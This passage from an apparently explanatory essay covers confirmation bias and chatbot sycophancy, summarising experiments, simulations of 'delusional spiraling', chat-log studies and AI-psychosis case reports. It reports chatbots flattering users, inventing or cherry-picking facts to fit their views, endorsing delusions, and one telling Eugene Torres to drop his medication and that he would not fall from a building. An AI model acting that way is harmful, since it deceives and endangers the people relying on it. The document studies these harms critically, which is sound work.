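| Three even numbers | Partly right | 1, 3, 5 gets a no, and 4, 6, 2 gets a yes |

If a guess is too narrow, no number of cases that fit it can reveal the mistake. Wason designed the task to have this property, and frameworks about people can easily have it too. Suppose nearly everyone on the team goes quiet when they hear about a change too late to influence it. Every silent Guardian then fits the leader's rule. To find the mistake, the leader would have to look at silent Starters and Finishers, and the framework gives no reason to do that. Even if the leader noticed one, the rule about second types would explain it away.

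### When the chatbot picks the examples

Wason's students at least chose their own examples, whereas in a chat the user often states the rule and the AI supplies the examples. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* tested the effect of this. Batista and Griffiths had 557 people use GPT-5.1 to play a version of Wason's game in which the true rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a set of numbers, stated their guess at the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. The first set was always 2, 4, 6. The chatbot chose the next two, following instructions that varied between groups.

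| How the chatbot chose the numbers | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To break the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions on choosing numbers | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The chatbot with no instructions on choosing numbers had much the same effect as the one told to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often. Their confidence also fell steeply, which was mostly good, since 70% of them were still wrong at the end.

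A fifth group used a chatbot told to praise people's thinking enthusiastically, again with no instructions about numbers. In this group, 11.8% found the rule, so adding praise didn't make discovery rarer than with the default chatbot. This fits the finding by Rathje and colleagues that one-sided facts, not validation, made people's political views more extreme.

Examples chosen to break a person's guess helped surprisingly little. The difference between 14.1% and 8.4% is not statistically significant. One likely reason is that a counterexample aimed at one guess may not rule out similar guesses. Someone who thinks the numbers go up by 2 and then sees 2, 8, 14 can switch to "going up in equal steps". A random set such as 18, 4, 10 rules out both guesses, along with "increasing numbers". If this is right, asking a chatbot for a counterexample to your theory is less useful than getting examples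 from a source that hasn't been given the theory.

More people dropped out of the random group than any other, with 16.1% never giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. This doesn't explain the main result, because even if all the dropouts were counted as failures, about 25% of the random group would still have found the rule. But it may mean that people dislike examples that keep breaking their rule, which would be a problem for anyone choosing to use such examples on their own.

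The task took a typical participant 5.4 minutes and had nothing at stake, so the percentages are weak evidence about a framework that someone has worked on for weeks. The argument behind the experiment applies more widely and doesn't depend on the user being biased or vain.

Call the user's existing evidence d0. The user tells the chatbot one explanation, and the chatbot makes up an example, d1, to fit it. Suppose users propose each possible explanation h as often as the existing evidence makes it probable. Then, averaged over the explanations they might propose and the examples they might get back,

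average of P(h | d0, d1) = P(h | d0)

Users as a group end up believing each explanation exactly as much as they did before the chat. The examples came from their own guesses, so they contain no new information about the world. But each user sees only examples that fit the explanation they proposed. If they treat these as independent evidence, they become more confident with every example, whether or not the explanation is true.

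The likelihood ratio shows how large the error can be. Suppose someone thinks that "even numbers going up by 2" and "any even numbers" are equally likely, and that one in 50 random sets of even numbers happens to go up by 2 (an invented figure). If 8, 10, 12 were a random example, it would be 50 times as probable under the narrow rule, a likelihood ratio of 50, and the person's confidence in that rule should rise from 50% to 98%. But if the chatbot chose 8, 10, 12 because it fitted the guess, it would have chosen it under either rule, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and confidence should stay at 50%.

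The same goes for a request like "Give me an example of a Guardian holding up a project." The chatbot can write a convincing example, but it could do so for any type the leader invented.

Conlon and Schwardmann cite this experiment and say their own evidence "should assuage such worries". The two results are compatible, because the sycophantic chatbot that brought their participants closer together also gave them some arguments against their leaning. Examples that all fit a rule give the user no evidence against it. A chat that starts with a two-page framework in the context is probably closer to the number game. Neither experiment followed people over many conversations, although PPC Land reported on a simulation in which agreeable replies led even perfectly rational users to confident false beliefs.

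In the worst cases, including the pseudoscientific theories in some people's chat logs, the framework starts to replace other sources of information. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) describes how users can come to trust a belief system they built with a chatbot more than consensus views, and to treat mainstream knowledge as irrelevant.

Handing the testing over to the AI only partly helps, because models have the same habit of testing cases they expect to fit their guess. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) had 12 models play 100 games in which they had to discover a hidden category. In one game, the model saw three vertebrates, and the category was "animals". As in Wason's task, the models' first guesses were usually too narrow. The best model, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the category in 75% of games, and only 27% of its tests were cases it expected to fit its guess. Models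 without extended reasoning found the category in 33% to 41% of games, and 66% to 82% of their tests were cases they expected to fit.

Prompts can reduce the habit. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods borrowed from research on humans. With one, the model had to take a feature of its last example and construct an example with the opposite feature. With the other, it had to find two rules at once, the hidden rule and the rule for everything that doesn't fit it. On average, the prompts raised success from 42% to 56% in the six set-ups where models reasoned at length before answering. In the other five, success started at about 19%, and asking for two rules lowered it in three of them. The newest models may need such prompts less, but a user can easily type "now change one feature of that example to its opposite".

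### The framework audit

Go through the framework outside the chat, one part at a time.

1. Write what the part forbids, meaning something you might really see that the part says won't happen.
2. Write down one real case that it gets wrong.
3. Write a rival explanation of the same behaviour and give it a name. Then look for cases that fit the rival.
4. Collect examples that somebody chose without seeing the framework, and check how well each explanation deals with them.
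5. Delete any part that would explain whatever happened.

Here is how the first three steps might go for the team leader.

| Part | What it forbids | A case it gets wrong | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardians go quiet when a plan changes because they want to protect what works. | A Guardian arguing for a change as soon as it comes up | Ruth, a Guardian, proposed the new rota herself. | "Late news": people go quiet when they hear too late to have a say. |
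| Starters lose interest once work becomes routine. | A Starter doing routine work well for a long time | Amir has done the monthly accounts for two years and still improves them. | "Overload": people neglect old tasks when they get new ones on top. |
| Connectors hold the team together. | Nothing, as written | None possible | "Seating": people talk most to whoever sits in the middle of the room. |
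| Everyone has a second type that comes out under stress. | Nothing | None possible | "Different plans": Amir liked one plan and disliked the other. |

The leader needs to drop the rule about second types. Under that rule, a Guardian who stays quiet is showing the first type and one who speaks up is showing a second, so the framework can't be wrong about anyone. Without it, the leader can no longer explain Amir's behavior, but that explanation was worthless. The leader could instead ask Amir what he disliked about the second plan.

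The rule about Connectors is only vague, so the leader may be able to save it by making it testable. "Projects without a Connector miss more deadlines" could turn out to be false, and the leader can check it by looking up the deadlines. If no testable version seems worth defending, the leader should drop this part too.

One counterexample doesn't disprove a rule about people, since such rules nearly always have exceptions. Ruth may be an unusual Guardian, or she may not be one. But if the leader responds to every exception by moving the person to another type, no case can count against the rule. It helps to write down who belongs to which type before looking at any cases.

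To gather examples, the leader could go through the calendar and list every change of plan in the past six months, noting who went quiet and when each person first heard about it. Better still, a colleague who has never heard of Guardians could do this. Suppose the list has 12 changes, and nearly everyone, whatever their type, went quiet over the five they heard about late, while hardly anyone did over the seven they heard about early. The sample is small, but it fits "late news" far better than the Guardian rule, and the leader could not have found this pattern by collecting stories about Guardians.

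A chatbot can also supply examples, as long as it can't see the framework. In a fresh conversation, the leader might write, "Describe ten ordinary ways people at work react when a plan changes. Make the people and their reasons as different as you can." Trying to sort these ten people into types shows whether the definitions are clear and which reactions they leave out. It can't show whether the framework fits the team, because the people are fictional.

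Naming the rival has the best experimental support. Klayman and Ha describe a 1980 version of Wason's game in which sets of increasing numbers were labelled "DAX" and all other sets "MED", instead of as fitting or not fitting the rule. People tried even fewer sets that went against their current guess, but did much better, because they treated MED as a second rule and looked for examples of it too. Looking for cases of "late news" is easier than looking for failures of your own idea. The results for random examples support the fourth step, although nobody seems to have tested the audit as a whole.

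### What frameworks are good for

The team leader might be left with one or two rules and a rival explanation that looks better than either. This is a good result for a few hours' work, because the framework led the leader to notice who goes quiet and when, and to find questions worth asking people directly, such as "Did you hear about this too late?"

A rule can also be useful even if it is too narrow. Bertolazzi and colleagues mention Newton's mechanics, which later turned out to be a special case of a broader theory. If the leader starts warning Guardians about changes early, the Guardians will probably speak up more, even if the framework's reason is wrong. But nobody will warn the Starters, who would have liked early warnings just as much.

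Looking for cases that fit a framework is often the right way to begin. According to Klayman and Ha, it works well under many realistic conditions, and Batista and Griffiths note that it is close to the best possible search when what you're looking for is rare. If only two people in a company of 300 ever block a project, it makes sense to start with the people the framework picks out rather than the rest.

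Some frameworks are meant to match the user's view. Batista and Griffiths say that matching it is often the correct behaviour in creative work. A novelist who has invented four guilds of magicians and wants a fifth in the same spirit needs a chatbot that follows the existing rules. Because the guilds are fictional, the main thing to check is whether they contradict each other.

The same is true of people's own values and preferences. If the leader wants to write down principles for running the team, the chatbot can reasonably develop them in whatever direction the leader chooses. But such documents tend to mix choices with claims about the team. The leader can simply decide that everyone should hear about changes early, but the claim that people who hear early don't object needs the same audit as the Guardians.

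## How repeated agreement becomes a loop

The team leader went back to the chatbot week after week, each time with a firmer version of the same four types. This is a validation loop, in which a user states a view, the chatbot supports it, and the user returns with a stronger version. If the user ends up highly confident in a belief far from reality, the loop is a delusional spiral.

People can end up in a validation loop without being gullible or unwell. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* with a simulated user who updates their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. The user's only mistake is to assume that the chatbot is impartial.

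### One round of the simulation

The user wants to know which of two claims is true, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts out undecided at 50%. In the simulation, the truth is that they are safe. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices one of the two views. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so in 70% of rounds, and says the opposite in the rest.
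2. The bot privately looks up two facts that bear on the question. Each fact points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The bot reports one fact. An impartial bot picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A flattering bot reports whatever best supports the view the user has just voiced, and makes it up if necessary.
4. The user updates their belief, treating the report as though it came from an impartial bot.

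Suppose the user has voiced doubts about the flu shot. The day's two headlines are about a study that found no link between vaccines and autism and a child who had a severe allergic reaction. An impartial bot is equally likely to mention either, while a flattering bot mentions the allergic reaction or falsely claims that the study found a link.

A fact that makes vaccines look dangerous has a probability of 3/5 if they are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Each report of such a fact multiplies the user's odds on the false view that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5, and each report pointing the other way divides them by 1.5. The user's confidence therefore depends only on how many more reports they have had for the false view than against it.

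| Extra reports for the false view | Odds of the false view | Confidence in it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 77% |
| 6 | 11.4 | 92% |
| 12 | 129.7 | 99.2% |

It takes twelve extra reports to push the user past 99% confidence, the level at which Chandra and colleagues count the spiral as "catastrophic", and no single report has to be very persuasive.

The first supportive report starts the loop. It leaves the user 60% sure, so they are more likely to voice the same view again, which makes the bot more likely to support it again. The bot isn't trying to convince the user of either view, and would have supported the opposite one just as readily if the user had started with it.

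### How often the simulated user went wrong

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 levels of flattery, from never to every round. A user could become certain of the falsehood even with an impartial bot, through a long run of misleading facts, but the settings imply that this happens to fewer than 0.8% of users. The share of users who became certain was significantly higher even when the bot flattered in only one round in ten, and it reached 50% when the bot always flattered.

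It stops at one half because a bot that always makes up support for whatever view the user expresses gives them no information about the world, so they are equally likely to become certain of either view. Chandra and colleagues write that the outcome depends on the opinion the user expressed first, which is slightly too strong. A user who is 60% sure of one view still voices the other in four rounds out of ten, and with these numbers the user ends up certain of the view they expressed first only about 74% of the time.

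Made-up facts would mislead people even without a loop, so the researchers also simulated a bot that made up facts at random. It led some users to false certainty, but fewer than the flattering bot did at every level. Although the two bots made up facts equally often, the flattering bot did more harm because its made-up facts followed what the user had just said.

The figure of one half is not a forecast for real chatbots. Chandra and colleagues cite a range of 50% to 70% from SycEval as a rough guide to real rates of flattery, but that test measured how often models gave way in an argument, not how they selected facts to mention.

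### Misleading someone with true facts

An obvious fix is to stop the bot from making things up, for instance by having it look up and cite sources. Chandra and colleagues simulated a bot that could report only true facts but could choose which one to report.

When the user voices the false view, this bot can report a fact that supports it if at least one of its two facts does. Both facts support the true view with probability 3/5 × 3/5 = 9/25, so the bot has a fact that supports the false view in the remaining 16/25, or 64%, of rounds. An impartial bot would report such a fact in 40% of rounds.

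The bot flatters true views too. When the user voices the truth, it reports a misleading fact only if both facts are misleading, which happens in 2/5 × 2/5 = 4/25, or 16% of rounds. An undecided user voices each view half the time, so they get a misleading fact in 40% of rounds, exactly as they would from an impartial bot. The trouble starts when they lean one way. If q is the user's confidence in the false view, the chance of a misleading report is

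0.64 × q + 0.16 × (1 − q) = 0.16 + 0.48q

This passes one half when q is about 71%. Below that, the reports still move the user towards the truth on average, but above it they move the user further away, even though every report is true. Three extra misleading reports are enough to take an undecided user past this point, to 77%.

The truthful bot caused far fewer catastrophic spirals than the bot that made things up. It still caused significantly more than the impartial bot, even when it flattered in only one round in ten. With these settings, a truthful bot that flatters in every round would lead about 15% of users to false certainty if the conversation had no time limit, and slightly fewer within 100 rounds.

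This limits what fact-checking can do. A user who checked every statement this bot made would find no errors, because the problem is the facts it left out. Rathje and colleagues' finding that one-sided facts drove the change in people's political views is consistent with this.

### What a warning can and can't do

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the bot may flatter but not how often. This user has to work out which claim is true and, at the same time, how far to trust the bot. The user can judge the bot by how often its reports support what they have just said.

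The table shows how often that happens to an undecided user, calculated from the simulation's settings.

| Rounds in which the bot flatters | Agreement from a bot that makes things up | Agreement from a truthful bot |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 65% | 57% |
| 60% | 80% | 64% |
| 100% | 100% | 74% |

Constant flattery with made-up facts is easy to spot because the bot agrees ten times out of ten, which an impartial bot would do in only about one in 1,000 conversations. But a bot that flatters in 30% of rounds will typically agree six or seven times out of ten. An impartial bot does the same about a third of the time, so the user learns very little from ten rounds about which bot they have.

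Moderate flattery is also more dangerous than constant flattery because the user keeps listening. A user who detects a constant flatterer discounts everything it reports and stays near 50% confidence, neither learning the truth nor becoming certain of a falsehood. A bot that flatters only sometimes is still worth some attention, so its slanted reports continue to affect what the user believes.

In the simulations, a bot that could make things up made warned users falsely certain significantly more often than an impartial bot did if it flattered them in 10% to 50% of rounds. The rate fell when it flattered them in 60% of rounds or more. With a truthful bot, the rate for warned users was above the impartial level whenever the bot flattered them in 20% of rounds or more. The truthful bot was more harmful to warned users than the one that could make things up. Chandra and colleagues think this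 is because selective truth is harder to detect statistically. The last column of the table supports this explanation, since even constant flattery produces agreement in only 74% of rounds.

They compare this to a known result in economics. A prosecutor who chooses what to investigate can raise the conviction rate even if the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing. In the standard example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor can get 60% convicted by arranging the evidence so that exactly half of those convicted are guilty, which is the minimum the judge's standard allows. The judge makes no error in reasoning.

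The paper's abstract correctly says that the effect "persists" after a warning, but in the simulation the warning removes most of the danger. PPC Land reports that the chart for warned users only goes up to 1.5%, compared with 60% for unwarned ones. The rate for warned users could hardly be much higher, because a perfect reasoner who starts undecided and knows every way the bot might behave can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of flattery they considered possible. Chandra and colleagues argue that even a tiny rate matters when a billion people use chatbots, but a simulation can't measure the real rate.

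A warning probably helps real people much less, because they don't adjust for flattery so precisely. Chandra and colleagues note that Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, whose delusional spirals were widely reported, both came to suspect their chatbots of flattery but carried on. They also cite studies in which some people who noticed flattery became more sceptical, while others accepted or liked it. Warnings about biased autocomplete suggestions made no difference.

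### What the simulation leaves out

The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* explains the paper's argument that if a perfect reasoner can spiral, we should expect real people to do worse. This is only partly right, because the simulated user reasons better than any real person but is in a much worse position. It starts with no strong opinion, has nobody else to ask, and gets facts only from the bot. The article also notes that nobody knows how often such spirals happen with real people and current chatbots.

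**Prior beliefs.** Chandra and colleagues report that users who start out leaning towards the truth spiral less often. With a bot that always flatters and makes things up, a user who starts 90% sure of the truth becomes certain of the falsehood in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, but a user who starts 90% sure of the falsehood almost always becomes certain of it.

*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) extended the simulation with equations from physics. The user's usual outlook pulls a belief back towards the middle, while feedback from the chatbot pushes it away. The strength of the feedback is the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's fondness for flattery, so it is zero if either is zero. The belief returns to the middle unless this strength exceeds a threshold, in which case it settles on one side. With the example settings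 for an unbiased user, the threshold is 1, and at a strength of 2 the user ends up about 90% sure of one view or the other.

Good outside evidence can correct a user's false belief, but only if it is strong enough to outweigh the feedback. In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, someone who has had 12 extra misleading reports would need outside evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 130 just to return to 50%. After one such report, a ratio of 1.5 would be enough, so it is far easier to correct a belief early. Ghosh and colleagues also find that a bot that cherry-picks true information is harder to counter. The strengths and thresholds in these studies don't come from measurements of real people, so they illustrate how a tipping point could work but not where it is.

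*Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) adds a social network in which everyone has a chatbot and is also drawn towards their friends' views. Friends alone don't help, because they are all in the same feedback loop, and the whole network stays stuck in the false belief. The network escapes when a few well-connected people get accurate information and pass it on. This result partly follows from the model's assumption that those people never give in to their friends. Still, it's a reasonable warning that friends who use the same chatbot in the same way aren't an independent check.

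A bot that always pushed back would stop the spiral in the original simulation, but it would also stop the user from learning. If a truthful bot always reported the fact that least supported the view the user had just expressed, it would undermine true views as well as false ones, and the user's confidence in the truth would hover around 71%. An impartial bot would usually raise it much higher.

A more critical chatbot has modest effects on real people. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, two were instructed to be agreeable to different degrees, and one had no such instructions. The version people used had no significant effect on how often they changed their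 opinion. Those who used the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose confidence than those who used the version without instructions, but they found it less respectful and less satisfying than the other three groups found theirs. Unlike the simulated user, a real one can switch to a chatbot that agrees.

Conlon and Schwardmann cite the simulation as a reason for concern, but in their simple mathematical model, users discount flattery because they know how much to expect. Flattery therefore distorts their choices only when there is more of it than they are used to. The warned user in the simulation is worse off because they have to work out how much flattery to expect as they go. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment supports their more hopeful account for single decisions, but each participant had only one chat about each problem, so no loop could develop.

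A simulation of beliefs also misses other harms. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that people in real spirals may spend too much time with the chatbot and withdraw from others. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* similarly objects that most accounts of feedback loops focus on particular beliefs.

### When the chatbot changes too

In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, only the user's belief changes. The bot has no memory and is just as likely to flatter in round 100 as in round 1. A real chatbot's replies depend on everything in its context, including the user's earlier messages and its own. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) argue that this lets user and chatbot amplify each other. The title refers to a psychiatric condition in which two people share and mutually reinforce a delusion. In their account, the chatbot validates a belief, the user holds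 it more firmly, and the user's next messages express that firmer belief, which makes stronger validation more likely.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that models defer to a user even when the user's approval isn't at stake, and that they also revise their answers in response to claims from outside sources. The researchers conclude that models treat a user's assertions as information and give them more weight than the evidence justifies. If so, a user who repeats a belief gives the chatbot more apparent evidence for it. Training a model to ignore such assertions could also make it worse at accepting valid corrections.

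To test mutual amplification, Dohnány and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a worker and another play a chatbot. The worker opened every conversation by saying that their team hadn't invited them to lunch and asking whether the team was trying to exclude them. The worker added that they might be overthinking it, "but it feels intentional". The researchers varied the worker's level of paranoia and gave the chatbot one of six styles, ranging from reinforcing the paranoia to asking questions about it. Each conversation lasted 10 turns, and a third copy of GPT-4o-mini rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10.

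Across 300 conversations, a more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid reply from the other. The coefficient was 0.450 from worker to chatbot and 0.374 from chatbot to worker. Multiplying them gives about 0.17, so only about a sixth of any extra paranoia returns to the side that started it, and these two effects alone would fade out. A lasting rise also requires paranoia to carry over from each side's own earlier messages, or some other influence that keeps raising it.

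The conversations show that the chatbot adapted to a paranoid user, but not that a person would respond as the simulated worker did. A language model told to act paranoid will tend to continue a paranoid story, whereas a real worker might go to lunch with the team the next day, get bored with the conversation, or ask a colleague what happened. The same model also played both parts and rated the results, so the two sides may have matched each other more closely than a person and a chatbot would. Dohnány and colleagues accept that simulated users can reveal little about human thinking and call much of their proposal speculative.

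In *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), Mehta, Moore and colleagues looked for the same pattern in chat logs from 19 people who had experienced delusional episodes while using chatbots. They had a language model label which of the 390,447 messages endorsed a delusion, then estimated how strongly earlier messages predicted later ones. Their statistical model fitted the logs much better when it allowed the chatbot to influence the person than when it allowed only the person to influence the chatbot.

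People had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, and that effect halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on people was weaker at first but lasted nearly twice as long. The largest effect overall came from the chatbot's own earlier messages, which on average roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. Each of the other effects raised the odds of such a message by less than half. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the initial push.

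This is better evidence than a simulation, but it isn't an experiment, so something outside the chat could have influenced both the user's and the chatbot's messages. The 19 people had severe experiences, and many belonged to a support group for people who felt chatbots had harmed them, so the figures may not apply to milder loops. The labels describe what people wrote, which may differ from what they believed. If the chatbot's messages keep a delusion going, starting a new conversation should help by removing them from the context, although the user can reintroduce the belief in their first message.

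## Recognising a harmful loop

Mehta and colleagues estimated how strongly the messages in 19 people's chat logs predicted one another, but did not analyse their content. Each person, or their family, had reported that using a chatbot harmed the person psychologically. Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) studied the content of the same people's logs in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*.

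### What the chat logs contain

The logs contain 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Moore and colleagues wrote 28 codes, or labels for what a message might do, such as "the user expresses isolation" or "the chatbot dismisses counterevidence". A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each message with the three before it and scored each code's fit from 0 to 10.

To check the model's labels, the researchers judged 560 messages, with three people reading each one. The model agreed with the majority 77.9% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model scored 0.57 against the majority, and the researchers scored 0.61 among themselves. The model was therefore nearly as consistent as a person on a task where people often disagree. But it seems to have applied the codes too readily. In the randomly drawn half of the sample, it marked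 49 messages as matching their code, while the human majority marked 25. The true percentages are probably lower than the published ones, though the error varies by code.

By the model's count, the chatbots restated what the user had said, without being asked to, in 36.3% of their messages. In 37.5% they ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. They often did both, rephrasing an idea, extending it and telling the user how important it was. A chatbot told one user that a design change they had described was the kind of thing that "becomes multibillion-dollar IP". The chemistry teacher's restatement changed "tired" to "burned out" once, but over thousands of messages a chatbot can inflate the same idea every day.

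Nine of the 19 logs contained new pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of faster-than-light travel. Many of the conversations began ordinarily. One person came for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another was discussing physics, came to believe they had invented a way to see the future, and decided to notify space agencies. That belief rested on a mistake in the chatbot's explanation, so at least part of the delusion arose in the chat. Across all the logs, Mehta and colleagues found that 28.6% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion, compared with 15.3% of the users' messages.

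The March 2026 preprint puts the share of chatbot messages that were sycophantic at more than 80% in one place and more than 70% in another. The researchers' later summary, which cites the published conference version, gives more than 70%. Even the lower figure includes every unrequested restatement, although a chatbot can restate a point without agreeing with it.

We also can't tell from this sample how common such experiences are, because people who had similar chats and shrugged them off had no reason to send in their logs. All 19 had signs of delusion because the researchers excluded logs without them. The researchers also had no formal diagnoses and no harmless conversations for comparison. If GPT-4o called ideas momentous just as often with everybody else, we couldn't use such praise to tell whether a conversation was going wrong.

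### Eugene Torres

In June 2025, Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times on Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant who had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal questions before he asked it about the theory that we live in a computer simulation. Torres was getting over a break-up at the time and had no history of mental illness that would explain what followed.

The chatbot told Torres that he was one of the "Breakers", souls placed inside false systems to wake them up. It advised him to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication and to have little contact with other people. He asked whether he could fly from the top of a 19-storey building if he believed it completely, and it replied that he would not fall.

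Torres eventually accused the chatbot of lying. It replied that it had manipulated him and others, and told him to expose it. He believed this too. But the confession was a response to his accusation, just as the story of the Breakers was a response to his questions, so it was no better as evidence. Someone who suspects that a chatbot is misleading them can't find out by asking it.

### How common this is

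Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied a much larger and more ordinary set of chats. They had Claude classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for the potential for three kinds of distortion:

- **Reality distortion:** the replies could give the user false beliefs, for example by confirming that the government is watching them.
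- **Value judgement distortion:** the user hands moral judgements to the chatbot, for example by asking whether they are a good person.
- **Action distortion:** the user lets the chatbot make personal decisions or write personal messages, then acts on them as they stand.

Reality distortion was the most common of the three severe forms, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Milder cases were far more common on some topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

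These are shares of conversations and can't be converted into shares of people. One of the 19 people in the study by Moore and colleagues submitted 984 conversations, while five submitted only one each. Claude also judged each conversation separately, so a belief that hardened slowly over twenty chats might never have counted as severe. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but one level is a large margin on a four-level scale. The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

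In conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion, the chatbot mostly validated what the user already believed or gave exact answers to questions nobody could answer. It rarely made things up. The beliefs were most often about what other people were thinking, so a typical case is more like a quarrel with a friend than a new theory of physics. The distortion usually grew as the conversation went on, as users looked for confirmation, built on it and rarely tested it.

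In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated chats, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, even where the user had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings fell well below average only where users had acted on the chatbot's advice, which they often regretted. This pattern makes sense because people who still hold a false belief don't know it is false. The people who rate chats may not be typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a franker reply.

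In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) puts this at 560,000 people, but cautions that the estimate comes from an automated analysis that has not been peer reviewed. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) notes that no one outside OpenAI has verified it.

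More importantly, the estimate doesn't separate people whom ChatGPT harmed from people who would have been ill anyway. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1 in 300 people have schizophrenia. If the rate is the same among ChatGPT users, the entire 0.07% could be people with schizophrenia, even if only about a fifth of those who have it showed signs that week. The number of people harmed could be far lower than 560,000, or higher if the classifier misses beliefs that people express calmly.

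### Cause, amplifier or symptom

Psychiatrists have described patients who became delusional during heavy chatbot use. The dispute is over whether chatbots cause such delusions, worsen an existing illness, or attract people who are already becoming ill. News outlets tend to call all these cases "AI psychosis", which isn't a formal diagnosis.

There are good reasons to think some people were already becoming ill. Delusions featured new technology long before chatbots. In 1919, the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who believed that a machine was controlling them. Diel and colleagues note that people in the early stages of a first psychotic episode often use search engines to look up the strange things they notice. A chatbot is now an obvious place to ask. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, think it equally plausible that an existing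 vulnerability leads to intensive chatbot use, which then makes the illness worse.

Patient records from Denmark fit the idea that chatbots worsen existing illness. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the health records of nearly 54,000 people with mental illness, and Futurism reports that they found 181 notes mentioning chatbots. Chatbot use had apparently harmed 38 patients, mainly by worsening delusions, though Aarhus University's *New research* also mentions mania, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. The 38 patients are about 0.07% of the total, which matches OpenAI's figure only by coincidence, because OpenAI's figure measures symptoms rather than apparent harm.

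Østergaard told NR Times (*AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*) that these cases are only the "tip of the iceberg", because the researchers could find only what staff had written down. He also thinks that part of the increase in cases came from staff becoming more aware of chatbots. The cases are probably undercounted, but some may also be wrongly attributed to chatbots, since a clinician who has read about AI psychosis may blame a chatbot for a relapse that would have happened without one.

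Single cases give more detail but are just as hard to interpret. Shah and Morrin describe a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history who took psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event, then slept for about five hours in six nights. He talked at length with GPT-4o, which told him that he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness". It also advised him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. Shah and Morrin consider drugs the more likely cause of his mania. But he refused the antipsychotic that doctors prescribed, citing the chatbot's advice. A chatbot can therefore do serious harm to someone even if it played no part in starting their illness.

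The case for chatbots as a cause of psychosis relies on people with no earlier psychosis, such as a 26-year-old woman in the US who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother. The chatbot had assured her that she wasn't crazy. Before this first episode, she had also been short of sleep and taking prescribed stimulants. She relapsed when she went back to the chatbot, but she had also stopped taking antipsychotics, which makes the relapse weaker evidence that the chatbot was the cause.

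A larger study of patient records leaves the same question open. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) reviews records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The records covered 215,712 mental health patients, and AI psychosis was rare among them, according to *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026). *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of the cases were people in their first episode of psychosis. This could mean that chatbots trigger psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. It could equally mean that people who don't yet know they are ill are the most likely to discuss their new beliefs with a chatbot and the least likely to recognise bad advice.

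The 2026 reviews are cautious because the evidence is limited. Diel and colleagues found seven papers on AI psychosis, of which six were conceptual and one tested chatbots on simulated users. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, conclude that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. They add that nobody knows how many people use chatbots just as intensively without trouble. *The Parallel Consultation*, another review, also concludes that the evidence can't establish whether chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse.

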